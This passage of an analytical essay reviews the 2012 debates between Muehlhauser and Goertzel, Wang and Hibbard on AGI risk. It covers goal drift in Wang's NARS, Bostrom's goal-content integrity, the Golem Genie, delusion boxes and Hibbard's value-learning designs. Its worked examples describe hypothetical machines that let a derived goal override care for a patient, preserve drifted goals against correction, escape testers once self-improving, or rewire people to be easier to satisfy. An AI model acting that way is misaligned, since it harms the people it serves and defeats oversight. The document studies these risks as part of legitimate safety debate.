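Goertzel said that the institute's core members shared strong intuitions and then constructed rational arguments for them, but that the arguments reached much weaker conclusions. They felt the Scary Idea was true, but could argue only that a superhuman AGI might plausibly kill everyone. They also felt that intelligent agents strongly converge on certain goals, but could argue only that a wide range of agents do. He admitted that he too had a strong intuition he couldn't fully defend. He believed OpenCog could reach human-level intelligence and, with a proper upbringing, turn out benevolent, but he could fully defend only the claim that this seemed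 plausible. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, made a similar criticism of the book of the same name, in which Bostrom later developed his ideas.

It described both sides fairly. An AGI might plausibly kill everyone or turn out benevolent, but the plausibility of either outcome doesn't justify much confidence that it will happen.

Goertzel then wrote that in a modern democracy, a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, even a large one, but stopping someone else's project takes either an ironclad argument or a lot of hysteria. His intuitions about OpenCog could attract people to help build it, but the institute's intuitions would not be enough to halt it. He acknowledged that Muehlhauser hadn't said he wanted to halt it. Goertzel was probably right about how societies behave. This works well enough for most projects because the people who start them bear much of the loss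 if they fail. But if an AGI wiped out humanity, the loss would fall on everyone, including people who had never shared its builders' intuition.

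## Pei Wang's objection that an intelligent system's goals change with experience

While Muehlhauser was finishing his debate with Goertzel, he was writing to Pei Wang, who taught at Temple University and edited the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*. *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012) contains their messages from 7 to 20 April. Wang had already agreed in private to the six points that Muehlhauser and Goertzel shared, depending on what "AGI" meant. Muehlhauser asked him for his definition, and whether humanity should speed up research on AI safety and slow down research on AI capabilities so that the first superhuman AGI would be safe. Wang thought this recommendation was wrong, mostly because of his view of intelligence.

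### Intelligence without enough knowledge or time

Wang defined intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment under what he calls the assumption of insufficient knowledge and resources (AIKR). Such a system has finite hardware, must respond in real time, and must accept information and tasks that nobody prepared it for, even when they conflict with what it already believes. In his online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang points out that when a disk is full, the user has to decide how to make space. An intelligent system would have to decide for itself. Ordinary programs also have limits, but they have enough knowledge and time for the jobs they accept, and they don't attempt the rest.

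This definition excludes AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI weighs every computable explanation of what it has observed and takes the action with the highest expected reward, which no real computer could do. Hutter and his colleague Shane Legg defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and thought that mentioning limited resources in the definition was unnecessary or wrong. They argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it the more intelligent of the two for having a smaller brain. Wang answered that intelligence is necessary because resources are scarce. He also argued that a limited system doesn't necessarily become more like an unlimited one as it gets more resources, so AIXI may not even be a useful approximation.

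Wang told Muehlhauser that most of the institute's conclusions were about systems like AIXI and had little to do with his own project or most others in the field. This would be a serious problem for a theorem about AIXI, but Omohundro based his argument on the example of a chess robot that needs electricity and spare parts, and scarcity gives such a robot more reason to gather resources.

### How goals change in NARS

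Wang's project is NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, which he has worked on since at least 1995. People give the system its original goals, and it derives further goals from them. If it has goal A and believes that B would help to bring about A, it may derive B as a goal. *A General Theory of Intelligence* explains that this belief only summarizes the system's experience and may be false. The system therefore keeps a score of how desirable B looks in light of all the goals it has considered, and pursues B only if the score is high enough.

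From then on, B competes for attention in its own right. The system doesn't permanently tie B to A, because it lacks the resources to track where every goal came from and because B may turn out to serve other goals. B can outlast A or even interfere with it. Wang calls this "goal alienation" and based the idea on the psychologist Gordon Allport's observation that human motives become independent of their origins. For example, people play games and listen to music for fun, whatever purpose these activities once served.

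A small invented example shows how this could go wrong. A robot has the original goal of bringing an old woman her medicine. It learns that it can do this only with a charged battery, so it derives the goal of keeping the battery full. Wang, Hammer and colleagues (2020), in *The Conceptual Design of OpenNARS 3.1.0*, describe the system's overall objective as achieving all its tasks as far as possible, weighted by priority. In simplified form, the robot tries to increase

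Σ pᵢ × hᵢ, summed over its tasks,

where hᵢ is how fully it achieves task i, from 0 to 1, and pᵢ is the task's current priority. Suppose that fetching the medicine achieves the medicine goal to 0.9 and leaves the battery goal at 0.3, while staying on the charger gives 0.1 and 1. At first the medicine has priority 0.9 and the battery 0.2. Over the following months the woman seldom needs medicine, but every other chore also leads the robot to want a full battery, and the priorities shift to 0.4 and 0.8.

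| | Fetch the medicine | Stay on the charger |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.81 + 0.06 = 0.87 | 0.09 + 0.20 = 0.29 |
| Months later | 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60 | 0.04 + 0.80 = 0.84 |

The robot now stays on its charger when she needs her medicine. Nobody gave it that preference, and it never decided to care less about her. The real program doesn't do such calculations before each action. It picks tasks partly by chance, favoring those with higher priority, and drops the lowest-priority items when its memory fills up.

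Wang argued in *Motivation Management in AGI Systems* (Wang, 2012), a paper for that year's AGI conference, that every AGI should have many separate goals, some vague and some in conflict. He held that designers and users are responsible for the goals they give the system, but that except in highly simplified cases, they can't be sure the goals it derives will be consistent with those. A LessWrong user posted an extract as *[link] Pei Wang*, and one reader asked whether Wang thought such inconsistency was unavoidable or desirable. His book suggests he thought it was both. In his view, a machine that derived only goals it could prove consistent with the originals would be an ordinary computer, and the motives people most admire in each other have drifted far from their biological origins.

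In the paper, Wang also agreed with Omohundro that an AGI is very likely to derive goals such as protecting itself and acquiring resources, whatever goals people give it. But he considered this account incomplete, because a system with such a goal need not pursue it at all costs. Humans have such goals too, and Wang thought the solution for both humans and machines is to keep dangerous goals from becoming dominant rather than to stop them from forming.

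This is a better reply than excluding AIXI. Wang accepts much of the instrumental convergence thesis but points out that it leaves out how much weight a useful goal gets against the others. But he didn't show how to keep that weight low. In NARS it depends on experience, and in the example ordinary experience was enough to make the battery the dominant goal. Ambitious humans also meet resistance from others of roughly equal power, while a superhuman machine might not.

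### Four reasons against putting safety first

Wang gave four reasons on 8 April for rejecting Muehlhauser's recommendation:

1. It relies on a speculative idea of what AGI will be. Most AGI researchers don't share the definition of intelligence in Muehlhauser's chapter with Salamon, and Wang believed that nobody would ever build that kind of AGI.
2. Only actual AI research will show which kind of AGI is possible, and banning research because of imaginary risks harms humanity as much as risky research does.
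3. If intelligence is adaptive, a friendly AI will result mainly from proper education, not proper design. Designing a safe AI is as impossible as requiring parents to have only babies who will never become criminals.
4. Yudkowsky's approach to Friendly AI has serious conceptual and theoretical problems, and most AGI researchers don't accept it. They had ignored it because they "have not bothered to criticize it", not because it was beyond dispute.

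In reply to the first reason, Muehlhauser said that his definition of AGI was broader than Wang's and included it. He and Salamon counted any system as an AGI if it was at least as good as humans at using resources efficiently to achieve goals in virtually every domain. A machine like AIXI or NARS could qualify. He asked whether Wang thought that nobody would build such a system, and whether humans were near a natural limit on the ability to achieve goals. Wang had objected that a definition covering such different designs supports only trivial conclusions, and he didn't answer the question about a limit. A broad definition can support useful conclusions, as "vehicle" does in a discussion of traffic deaths, but Muehlhauser still had to show that his conclusions hold for systems that work like NARS.

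Muehlhauser agreed that only actual work would show what is possible, but argued that a very broad range of systems about as adaptable as humans would share certain instrumental goals. He had also asked for capabilities research to be slowed, not banned. To test Wang's principle that only more research on all related topics makes AGI safer, he asked whether scientists should vigorously try to make the virologist Ron Fouchier's altered H5N1 bird flu even deadlier. Wang did not discuss the virus, but answered that nobody currently had the evidence or argument to ask others to slow their research for safety.

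Muehlhauser couldn't tell whether he disagreed with Wang about education. The most promising approach he knew of, along the lines of Coherent Extrapolated Volition, would also have a machine start by learning human values, but its designers would specify in advance what it should learn and how it should use the result.

Muehlhauser conceded that Friendly AI "may be incoherent and impossible", and wrote that it looked impossible at the time. He still wanted people to work on it because it might be the only way to secure a good future, and because hard problems often look impossible until someone has a key insight. His concession comes close to Goertzel's complaint in 2010 that a proof of safety was out of reach, but Muehlhauser took the difficulty as a reason for more research.

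Wang's remark about the AGI community is weak evidence against Friendly AI, because if most researchers had not bothered to criticize the idea, outsiders can learn little about its faults from their rejection of it. Two days later Wang named some faults. He argued that the goals a system derives don't follow logically from the goals its designers give it. People also rarely agree on anything, so it is unclear who would write the specification. And a system with perfectly good goals can still do damage out of ignorance when it meets a new situation. Human experts can do the same, and better goals would not prevent it.

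### Whether Wang's system would protect its goals

Muehlhauser gave his main answer on 19 April. He accepted that an AGI would change its instrumental goals as it learned, but thought an advanced one would have reason to preserve its final goals. He quoted Bostrom's argument for goal-content integrity, that an agent has a reason now to stop anyone, including itself, from changing what it will want later.

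Bostrom limited this argument to final goals, since any intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns. He also listed four situations in which an agent might deliberately change a final goal:

- Social signaling: an agent might come to value keeping promises for its own sake, and let others verify this, so that they will trust it with a deal.
- Social preferences: others may care what the agent wants, and it may want to please or frustrate them.
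- Preferences about its own goals: an agent may want to become the kind of agent that compassion motivates.
- Storage costs: an agent may discard part of its utility function if that part takes up a lot of memory and will probably never affect a decision.

Bostrom acknowledged that humans often let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what they value. Someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have one, expecting to love the child for its own sake later.

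Some of the changes Wang described are only changes in subgoals, which Bostrom allowed for. If the medicine robot finds a shorter route to the pharmacy, its plan changes but its purpose doesn't. Goal alienation is different, because the battery goal began as a means to another goal and continued after it had stopped serving that goal. In his reply, Muehlhauser treated all such goals as instrumental, but NARS doesn't permanently rank original goals above derived ones. Wang had told him a week earlier that it is wrong to assume the initial goals will always dominate.

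Even if the weighted sum is the system's real final goal, a robot that protected it would have no reason to protect the old woman's interests. The sum gives the most weight to whatever has high priority at the moment, so it remains the same objective when the battery displaces the medicine.

Bostrom's argument also gives the agent a reason to resist a change to its goals, but that reason can affect only what the agent decides. Wang's robot never considers whether to care less about medicine. The goal's priority fades over time, or the goal drops out when the robot's memory is full. In Bostrom's exception for storage, which is a little similar, the agent judges that part of its utility function isn't worth keeping. Wang's robot makes no such judgment, so Muehlhauser's quotation doesn't show that its original goal would survive.

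The argument might still apply once a system understood itself well enough. While the medicine goal was strong, the robot could learn that its goals tend to fade and derive a new goal of reminding itself of them. In a footnote to *Goal Generation and Management in NARS*, Hahm, Xu and Wang (2021) suggest that re-entering goals periodically may overcome their temporary nature. They may have had human users in mind, but a capable machine could do the same for itself. It would then preserve whatever goals were strong when it discovered the method. If the battery goal had already become dominant, the robot would preserve that one. Such a machine would be worse for people than one that kept its designers' goals or one that could still be taught.

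Wang also went further than AIKR justifies when he said that an AGI's goals will necessarily change. A machine with too little memory for all its goals may still have enough for one. NARS has a core program that stays fixed for the system's whole life, so designers could presumably fix the priority of one goal as well. A reader of the dialogue noted that no upbringing makes humans as self-sacrificing as worker ants, because humans keep an instinct for self-preservation, and asked why builders couldn't fix an attitude in an AGI even more firmly. Another reader answered on Wang's behalf that people might not know how to train an AI that lacks human-like instincts. Wang could also reply that a fixed goal would not control the goals the system derived from it through mistaken beliefs. That is a good objection to a guarantee of safety, but it doesn't show that fixing a goal is useless.

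Muehlhauser gave the example of a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to finish Super Mario Bros. in half an hour, and thought people could be fairly sure it would succeed. That prediction is reasonable if the machine has a single known goal that does not change. Wang denied that an intelligent machine would have such a goal, and the example gives no reason to think it would.

### Raising a machine like a child

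Unlike Goertzel, Wang did not expect intelligence itself to discourage bad goals. He called intelligence "morally neutral" and wrote that people can give a system any goals at the start, and that the same design can develop very different goals through different experiences. This view is close to the orthogonality thesis, so he relied almost entirely on the system's upbringing for safety.

*A General Theory of Intelligence* describes how that would work. Educators first control what the system experiences, either by choosing its materials or by letting it interact only with a tutor, then let it explore freely once it is mature enough. Good education would matter even more than it does for a child, because people could copy a well-taught system's memory into other machines, along with any faults the educators had missed. Wang thought it practically impossible to control a complicated system's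 experience completely, and he believed that a system under such control would not be fully intelligent, so education can't guarantee safety either.

Wang concluded that researchers should carry on and use their best judgment. He argued that people can't develop a theory of how to educate AGIs without knowing how AGIs work, and that they will learn most of it from "baby AGIs", as parents learn from children. Muehlhauser replied that most of the open problems on his list don't require a working AGI. For example, philosophers can study what people actually want without one.

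Wang's argument gives a good reason to build weak systems and study them. It also undermines the institute's plan to wait for a proof, since on his view the proof would never come. But it gives no reason to build strong systems at full speed, and his doubts about control count against doing so. Parents can accept that a child may turn out badly because one bad adult can do limited harm and the police can usually deal with it. If a machine could escape that kind of control, a small chance of its turning out badly would matter far more. Wang was right that Muehlhauser had not shown how likely a disaster was, but his own claim that designers can't control what goals their machines will develop is part of the case for expecting one.

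One reader of Muehlhauser and Wang called Wang's position a grand rebuttal of spending more on AI safety but "no argument at all" against cutting funds for capabilities research. The reader wrote that children routinely grow up to be awful people, and that an AGI would lack the predictable drives and physical limits that keep most of them in check. Another reader thought the comparison with children too pessimistic, because builders could watch an AGI's thoughts directly, copy the versions that turned out well, and raise it in a controlled virtual world, none of which parents can do. This reader also doubted that anyone could cut funding widely enough to stop progress worldwide. Someone else pointed out that children generally grow up to be average people rather than Genghis Khan, and was told that an average person with superhuman power might be dangerous enough.

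One commenter set aside the tribal side of the exchange and thought the institute should take seriously the claim that even a Friendly AI might need experiments with toy models before launch, because working everything out on paper might not be enough. The objection was that once a program can improve itself, running a test may amount to releasing it. One participant compared the testers to monkeys who keep a man in a cave and make him produce food and toys. They threaten him whenever he approaches the entrance, but don't worry when he sits quietly at the back building a machine gun from spare parts. Another proposed working out how long a program would need to surpass its author and running it for less time. Critics replied that nobody yet knew how to measure self-improvement, and that an unusually talented program might be much faster than average. These replies support keeping the first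 experiments small, which is compatible with both Wang's baby AGIs and a slower pace afterwards.

### Jargon and a missing paper

Readers commented on Muehlhauser's writing as much as on his arguments. In his paragraph on whether Friendly AI was possible, he had written that Yudkowsky "once proclaimed" that people should shut up and do the impossible, and had linked ordinary phrases such as "wrong question" to LessWrong posts. One reader found this alienating and potentially condescending, and thought it muddled Muehlhauser's point. Others agreed that a professor of AI didn't need a blog post to explain what a wrong question is, though a longtime LessWrong member found the paragraph wonderfully clear.

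A reader new to the subject found Wang far more convincing than Muehlhauser, because Wang's points were clear without background reading, while following Muehlhauser's required reading papers that AGI researchers did not think highly of. Another newcomer had the same first reaction but came to distrust it, because Wang, a professor, wrote as if to someone who had read a couple of books, and this reader suspected that real progress on the problem would be harder to follow.

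Wang had not read *The Superintelligent Will*, the paper Muehlhauser relied on most. He wrote on 10 April that he could not access it, and guessed that Bostrom had made additional assumptions. Muehlhauser replied that Bostrom's website linked to it, and he promised to email Wang a copy. He later told readers that he wished Wang had read the articles he kept linking to. One reader advised him to name one or two essential papers at the start, because nobody reads five links in an email from someone they don't yet take seriously. Another was dismayed by Wang's low opinion of the institute's arguments, and thought that winning the AGI community's support would take better communication.

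Wang ended the exchange on 20 April, the day after receiving the quotation about final goals. He thought they had made their beliefs clear and could analyze them later in proper publications. He listed Bostrom's paper in the references of *Motivation Management in AGI Systems*, where he still maintained that an intelligent system's goals inevitably change as it gains experience.

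## Bill Hibbard's objection that a capable machine could learn human values

Wang doubted that designers could control what an intelligent machine would want. Bill Hibbard, an emeritus senior scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, was more hopeful about the engineering and worried mainly about whose wishes the machine would serve. *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012) contains messages the two exchanged from 8 April to 7 July, in a debate that overlapped with the other two and ended after both. Hibbard accepted the usual six points, but he had Muehlhauser change "a potential existential risk" to "existential and other serious risks" because he was thinking of harms short of extinction.

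Hibbard first objected to a warning in Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter that specifying human values may be extraordinarily difficult and that teaching them to an AI may be no easier. He found this too pessimistic because people learn what others value by spending a long time close to them, and a much more intelligent machine should be better at it. He also argued that human values are part of the world, so an accurate model of the world would include them. Even Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition assumed that a machine could learn what people value. On 16 April Hibbard argued that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity's existence is intelligent enough to learn human values.

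Muehlhauser agreed that a capable machine could learn human values, provided the request to do so made sense, but he replied that "capability does not imply motivation". A con artist may understand a victim's hopes better than her friends do and use that knowledge to rob her. Muehlhauser wrote that billions of possible goal systems would lead a superintelligence to cause human extinction. He compared getting the first superintelligence to learn human values and maximize them to making the first atomic bomb explode in the shape of an elephant. Rob Bensinger later made the same point about motivation in the title of a 2013 essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care".

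### The Golem Genie

Muehlhauser's own genie came from a chapter he had written with Louie Helm, also of the institute, for the same Springer volume as his chapter with Salamon. *The Singularity and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2011), an abstract from the previous November, had summarized the chapter. The full text was later titled *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012).

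An unstoppable genie appears and announces that it will return in fifty years. You must then give it a consistent set of moral principles, which it will enforce throughout the universe forever. If you have none ready, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory that anyone states to it. Muehlhauser and Helm named it after the golem of Jewish folklore, which in some stories does exactly as told and polishes a dish until it is as thin as paper. The genie has two dangerous properties. Its "superpower" lets it reach its goals by efficient methods that nobody expected. Its "literalness" means that it recognizes only precise specifications and has no common sense to fill the gaps. Muehlhauser and Helm argued that a superintelligent machine would have both, and tried out several moral theories on it:

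- Maximize pleasure: the machine might fill the universe with tiny digital minds, each repeating one perfectly pleasant experience. If the programmers defined pleasure by what happens in human brains, it might alter those brains so that lying still on the ground felt wonderful.
- Minimize suffering: it could painlessly kill everyone.
- Satisfy human desires: people's desires conflict, both with each other's and among themselves, so it might rewire everyone to want something easy to provide.
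- Obey rules: it would look for a way around any rule outside its goals, as Muehlhauser also told Goertzel. If the rules were among its goals, someone would have to define words like "harm", which leads back to the trouble with defining pleasure.

They also rejected letting a machine learn ethics from examples. A well-known story illustrates a mistake that a learning program can make. In the story, the army trained a neural network to spot tanks among trees, but the photographs with tanks were taken on one day and those without on another, so the network learned to recognize the weather. Yudkowsky had told the same story in *Magical Categories* (2008), where he admitted he had never found its original source and that it might not be true.

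The genie is a good warning to anyone who wants to write a moral theory into a powerful machine. Muehlhauser and Helm offered it as an aid to intuition and acknowledged that they couldn't show every theory would fail. The thought experiment also assumes much of what Goertzel had disputed, since the genie is unstoppable from the start and never lets anyone correct its instructions.

Hibbard told Muehlhauser that maximizing pleasure is a poor summary of human values and that any summary a person could write would also be inaccurate. He noted that linguists had spent generations writing rules of language, but programs built on those rules worked poorly, and programs that learned from large amounts of real language did better. He expected that machines would likewise do better by learning human values than by following a written account of them.

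Muehlhauser and Helm cited evidence that supports Hibbard on this point. In one experiment, researchers asked men which of two women's faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. Few noticed, and many gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. One man said he liked the woman's smile, though he had picked a solemn face. People who misreport their own preferences this easily can't write a reliable list of their values. They may also mislead a machine that learns by asking them.

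### Knowing values and being built to serve them

"Capability does not imply motivation" refutes the claim that a machine will care about human values once it knows them, but not the claim that engineers could install a learned model of those values as the machine's utility function. Hibbard's messages suggest he was making the second claim. He wrote on 16 April that once people knew how to build intelligent machines, "we can apply those machines to learning human values". Four days later he described an AI whose utility function was a model of human values, and argued that it would collect atoms only as far as doing so served those values.

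Hibbard had held this view for more than a decade. In a 2001 article that Yudkowsky quotes in *Magical Categories*, Hibbard proposed that relatively simple machines first learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Designers would then "hard-wire the result of this learning" as the emotional values of more complex machines. Yudkowsky answered that such a machine might cover the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called this contradictory because it assumed a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face.

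In *Magical Categories* Yudkowsky replied that telling two things apart is different from knowing which of them people want. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways of sorting them into smiles and everything else. Any realistic set of labeled examples fits an enormous number of these sortings. A machine could tell a molecular smiley from a face and still count both as smiles if no example had ruled that out.

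This is a better objection to Hibbard than the remark about motivation, because even if engineers install what the machine learned, it may have learned the wrong thing. But the size of the number doesn't show that learning will fail. The same arithmetic applies to face recognition, yet that worked reasonably well by then because learning programs favor some ways of generalizing over others. The danger is greatest in situations unlike any of the examples, and a superintelligence could create many of those.

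Muehlhauser and Hibbard never separated these claims in the dialogue. One reader, who thought they had talked past each other, agreed with Hibbard that a sufficiently intelligent machine could learn human values. The reader added that an unfriendly machine might learn them in order to manipulate people, and that the hard part was making a machine want to satisfy those values.

### Computing utility from a learned model

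Hibbard told Muehlhauser that he was working on the technical problem in a paper then under review, *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011). The *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* accepted it on 25 April, in the middle of their debate. The paper dealt with machines that deceive themselves. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent alter its own observations. An agent designed only to maximize its reward reading will use the box to show itself the highest reading all the time, and will neglect the work its designers wanted done.

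Hibbard's solution was to score the agent's model of the world instead of its observations:

1. The agent spends a training period acting and observing, which produces a history h.
2. It looks for the program q that best explains h, by maximizing P(h | q) × 2^(−length of q). The second factor favors short, simple explanations. The winning program is its model of the world.
3. Software matches the designers' description of what they care about to some part of that model. In Hibbard's example, the utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, so the agent must find John Smith and his health in its model.
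4. The agent calculates its utility as Σ P(z | h, q) × u(h, z), summed over the possible histories z of the model's internal states.

If the agent thinks it 70% likely that John is healthy, its utility is 0.7. Showing itself a fake picture of a healthy John doesn't raise its utility, because its history shows that it made the picture.

One of Hibbard's two test cases shows why such an agent would keep observing its environment. The agent can see a switch that holds its position for four steps and then resets at random, and it earns a point whenever it correctly predicts the next position. If it watches the switch, it can be certain of three predictions in every four and must guess the other, for an average of (3 + 0.5) ÷ 4 = 0.875. If it used the delusion box to replace its view of the switch with one of its own making, its average would fall to 0.5, so it doesn't use the box.

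Hibbard's paper addresses one of the open problems Muehlhauser had listed in 2011, how to give an AI preferences about the outside world rather than its reward signal. Muehlhauser and Helm cited it in a footnote to their chapter as an example of the kind of goal system they had in mind. Muehlhauser had reason to welcome the paper, since he told Hibbard that most of the difficulty lay in building an AI that could take a goal like "learn human values" at all. But Hibbard gave two examples and no general proof, and he assumed that software could match a description to the right part of the agent's model of the world, which is most of the problem for human values. He also proved that, under certain assumptions, such an agent would not choose to change its utility function, so it would not choose to correct a wrong match.

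Hibbard applied the idea to human values in a paper for that December's AGI conference at Oxford. He saw a chicken-and-egg problem, because learning human values takes a powerful AI, and a powerful AI is safe only if it already has those values. Hibbard, in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, therefore divided the work between two agents. The first only watches, while many separate agents of about human ability talk with people, and then it reports a model of the world that includes every person. The second agent acts. To judge a possible future, it lets the modeled version of each person explore a simulation of that future and rate it from 0 to 1. Its utility is

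U = Σ f(rating) ÷ N, summed over N people,

where f rises more steeply at low ratings, so that helping unhappy people counts for more. With f(x) = x(3 − x) ÷ 2, for example, raising someone from 0.2 to 0.4 adds 0.24 to the sum, and raising someone from 0.8 to 1 adds only 0.12.

The agent can't gain by making people easier to please, because it uses models of them as they were before it acted. Hibbard's earlier proposals lacked this protection. Two months after the dialogue ended, he admitted in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012) that an AI built on those proposals would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy. Muehlhauser and Helm had described the same failure, and Yudkowsky had predicted in 2008 that Hibbard's machine would wire people's faces into permanent smiles. Hibbard credited Hutter and Daniel Dewey for the general point, but he still thought the smiley-face argument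 was wrong.

The two-agent design is a serious attempt to install learned values, but it needs safe agents with human-level ability before it can begin. The institute doubted that anyone knew how to build them. Hibbard wrote that he could not prove the second agent would avoid all unintended behavior, and he thanked Muehlhauser for helpful discussions. Hobson (2012) reported for the university, in *Bill Hibbard Awarded Turing Prize*, that the institute gave the paper its Turing Prize, a 2012 award for work on AI risk.

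### What "learn human values" means

Hibbard had asked Muehlhauser to explain why the problem seemed so hard to him. Muehlhauser answered on 1 May by examining the instruction "Learn human values and maximize their satisfaction". He thought people were "fundamentally, philosophically confused" about what it meant, which was a worse problem than having trouble writing it precisely enough for a machine. He asked whether "human" would include infants, people with severe brain injuries, or minds uploaded to computers, whether someone's values are the signals in the brain's reward system or what the person would want after careful reflection, and how a machine should combine the wishes of people who disagree. Muehlhauser concluded that building a Friendly AI seemed to require solving huge parts of philosophy, and philosophers had settled few of their questions in 2,500 years.

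This applies to Hibbard's proposal. Suppose a machine has a perfect model of a smoker who wants to quit. It can predict that she will buy cigarettes tonight, regret it tomorrow, and be glad a year from now if someone stops her. But nothing in the model is labeled as her values, so somebody has to decide what the machine should serve, however intelligent it is.

Hibbard made these decisions by stipulation in his later design. The designers compile a list of people, each person's values are defined as the ratings a model of that person gives to possible futures, and everyone uses the same scale. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) added that parents or guardians would answer for young children. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (Hibbard, 2019), he called the function that favors dissatisfied people "a hack" and saw no good theoretical answers for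 human utility values.

Still, Muehlhauser's questions don't fully support his conclusion. Translation programs became useful even though philosophers had not agreed on what meaning is. Engineers would need to settle the philosophy first only if a slight error in defining human values for a powerful machine would lead to disaster.

### Whether people's combined preferences would rule out extinction

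Hibbard thought that learning human values could tolerate a good deal of error, at least where extinction was concerned. He acknowledged that people's preferences are inconsistent, change with experience and propaganda, and differ from person to person. But on 9 May he argued that every reasonable person gives human extinction the lowest possible value, so a broad range of ways of combining preferences would also give it the lowest value. He asked Muehlhauser whether he agreed and, if so, how this led to a high probability of extinction.

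Muehlhauser replied on 10 June with three objections. First, most people think some fates are worse than death, so extinction would not get the lowest value. Second, some people would prefer extinction without much suffering to the present state of the world. The philosopher David Benatar had argued in *Better Never to Have Been* that coming into existence is a harm, and many people who want above all to reduce suffering agree with his conclusion. Third, even if the designers tried to give extinction a terrible score, they would still have to specify it to a powerful and literal-minded machine. Muehlhauser mentioned the science fiction story "With Folded Hands", in which machines told to "serve and obey and guard men from harm" leave people no freedom.

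Hibbard conceded some of the wording. He changed "maximally negative" to "nearly maximal" and withdrew the word "broad", because he had meant a range of adequate methods rather than almost any method. But he thought that people who prefer death usually see no other escape from illness, abuse or poverty, and that a powerful AI could offer them one. He considered Benatar's book an inaccurate expression of human values, since natural selection has made people want to survive. He also pointed out that the instruction in the story was a plot device, not an attempt to combine people's values, and that it does not cause human extinction in the story.

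Hibbard's answers to the first two objections are mostly convincing. A machine would avoid human extinction if it could bring about an outcome that people rate higher, even if they rate other outcomes lower. A small minority can't change the result. If one person in twenty rated extinction at 1 and everyone else rated it at 0, the average would be 0.05. Muehlhauser reasonably asked whether Hibbard's "human values" included the results of philosophical reflection. People's current ratings would surely count against extinction, but nobody knows exactly what people would want after a machine had extrapolated their values, as Yudkowsky's method requires.

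However, a low score for extinction doesn't stop a machine from risking it. Suppose everyone rates extinction at 0, the present world at 0.5 and a much better world at 0.9. A plan with a 60% chance of the better world and a 40% chance of extinction scores 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, so a machine that maximizes the average rating would choose it over leaving things alone. Hibbard shows that such a machine wouldn't aim at extinction, but to show that it would keep people safe, he would also need the ratings to reflect how much risk people are willing to accept.

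The objection about specification is harder to answer. Hibbard's later design helps because modeled people judge each future, so nobody has to define "human" or "harm" for every case. But the design works only if the models stay accurate for futures unlike anything people have experienced. A machine that searches for the highest-rated future may find one that the models rate too highly.

On 24 June Hibbard agreed that a powerful, literal machine with a badly specified utility function would be a serious risk, but asked "how narrow is the target" for avoiding extinction. Muehlhauser replied that people would hate many other futures too. An AI might lobotomize everyone, keep people in zoos, or satisfy every human value except novelty and replay one wonderful experience until the Sun explodes. These examples make a good future a smaller target, but they don't show how hard it is to avoid extinction,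 the outcome that Hibbard had asked about and that the Scary Idea predicts. Neither offered an estimate. In April Hibbard had suggested that they disagreed because their intuitions differed, and had said that he had no proof of a solution.

### Whom the machine would serve

Hibbard was more afraid of an AI that understood the values of its "wealthy and powerful human masters" and dominated everyone else for their benefit. *The End of Rough Equality of Intelligence*, his abstract for the 2011 AGI conference, describes how this might happen. People today have roughly the same intelligence, in that they can all learn one another's languages. Once money can buy a larger artificial brain and a larger brain can earn more money, differences in intelligence will keep growing. The most intelligent will eventually use languages that others can never learn, which will shut most people out of decisions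 about society. Hibbard expected the public to support designs that prevent an AI from seizing control of everyone, but thought politics would probably favor AI that serves the rich and powerful.

Hibbard told Muehlhauser that experts who played down the dangers of AI, such as Kurzweil, considered only the risk that a machine would escape human control. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, similarly complains that fears of malicious superintelligence have overshadowed the political and economic risks. Hibbard wanted a public movement for AI that benefits everyone, like the movements for civil rights, consumer safety and arms control. He also argued that the institute's own plans required politics. Slowing AI research worldwide would take an intense political effort, which he thought would fail because businesses, investors, politicians and armies all wanted the technology.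 If researchers discovered how to build safe AI, governments would still have to make everyone use the discovery.

Muehlhauser shared the concern and wasn't sure whether the political or the technical problem was harder. He doubted that the public could make wise decisions about something so complex, and thought experts might do no better. He thought slowing research was very difficult but possible, since a few people did the most promising work on AGI and might change their minds, as the physicist Joseph Rotblat did when he left the Manhattan Project. Governments might also treat superintelligence as a weapon of mass destruction, although that could start an arms race. At the end of the dialogue, he wrote that he was very worried about AI built for a narrow group, and just as worried about well-meaning builders who didn't take unintended consequences seriously.

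One reader was more dismissive, arguing that a project favoring a small club would struggle to attract money and support because people object to unfairness. Even if the club succeeded, the reader added, its members would care a little about everyone else. If their AI spent 0.001% of its resources on the rest of humanity, the result would be worse than a Friendly AI by a factor of 100,000, which the reader considered negligible next to the difference between a Friendly AI and an unfriendly one. Another reader suggested replacing "AI project" with "company" in the argument about unfairness. Investors routinely fund companies that exist to benefit their owners, and the first reader conceded the point. The 0.001% figure is also a guess about how kind people with absolute power would be, and Hibbard had argued that power corrupts.

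His own design shows how closely the political problem is tied to the technical one. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote a second version of the utility function, in which each person's rating has its own weight:

U = Σ c(d) × rating(d), summed over the people d on the list, with the weights c(d) adding up to 1.

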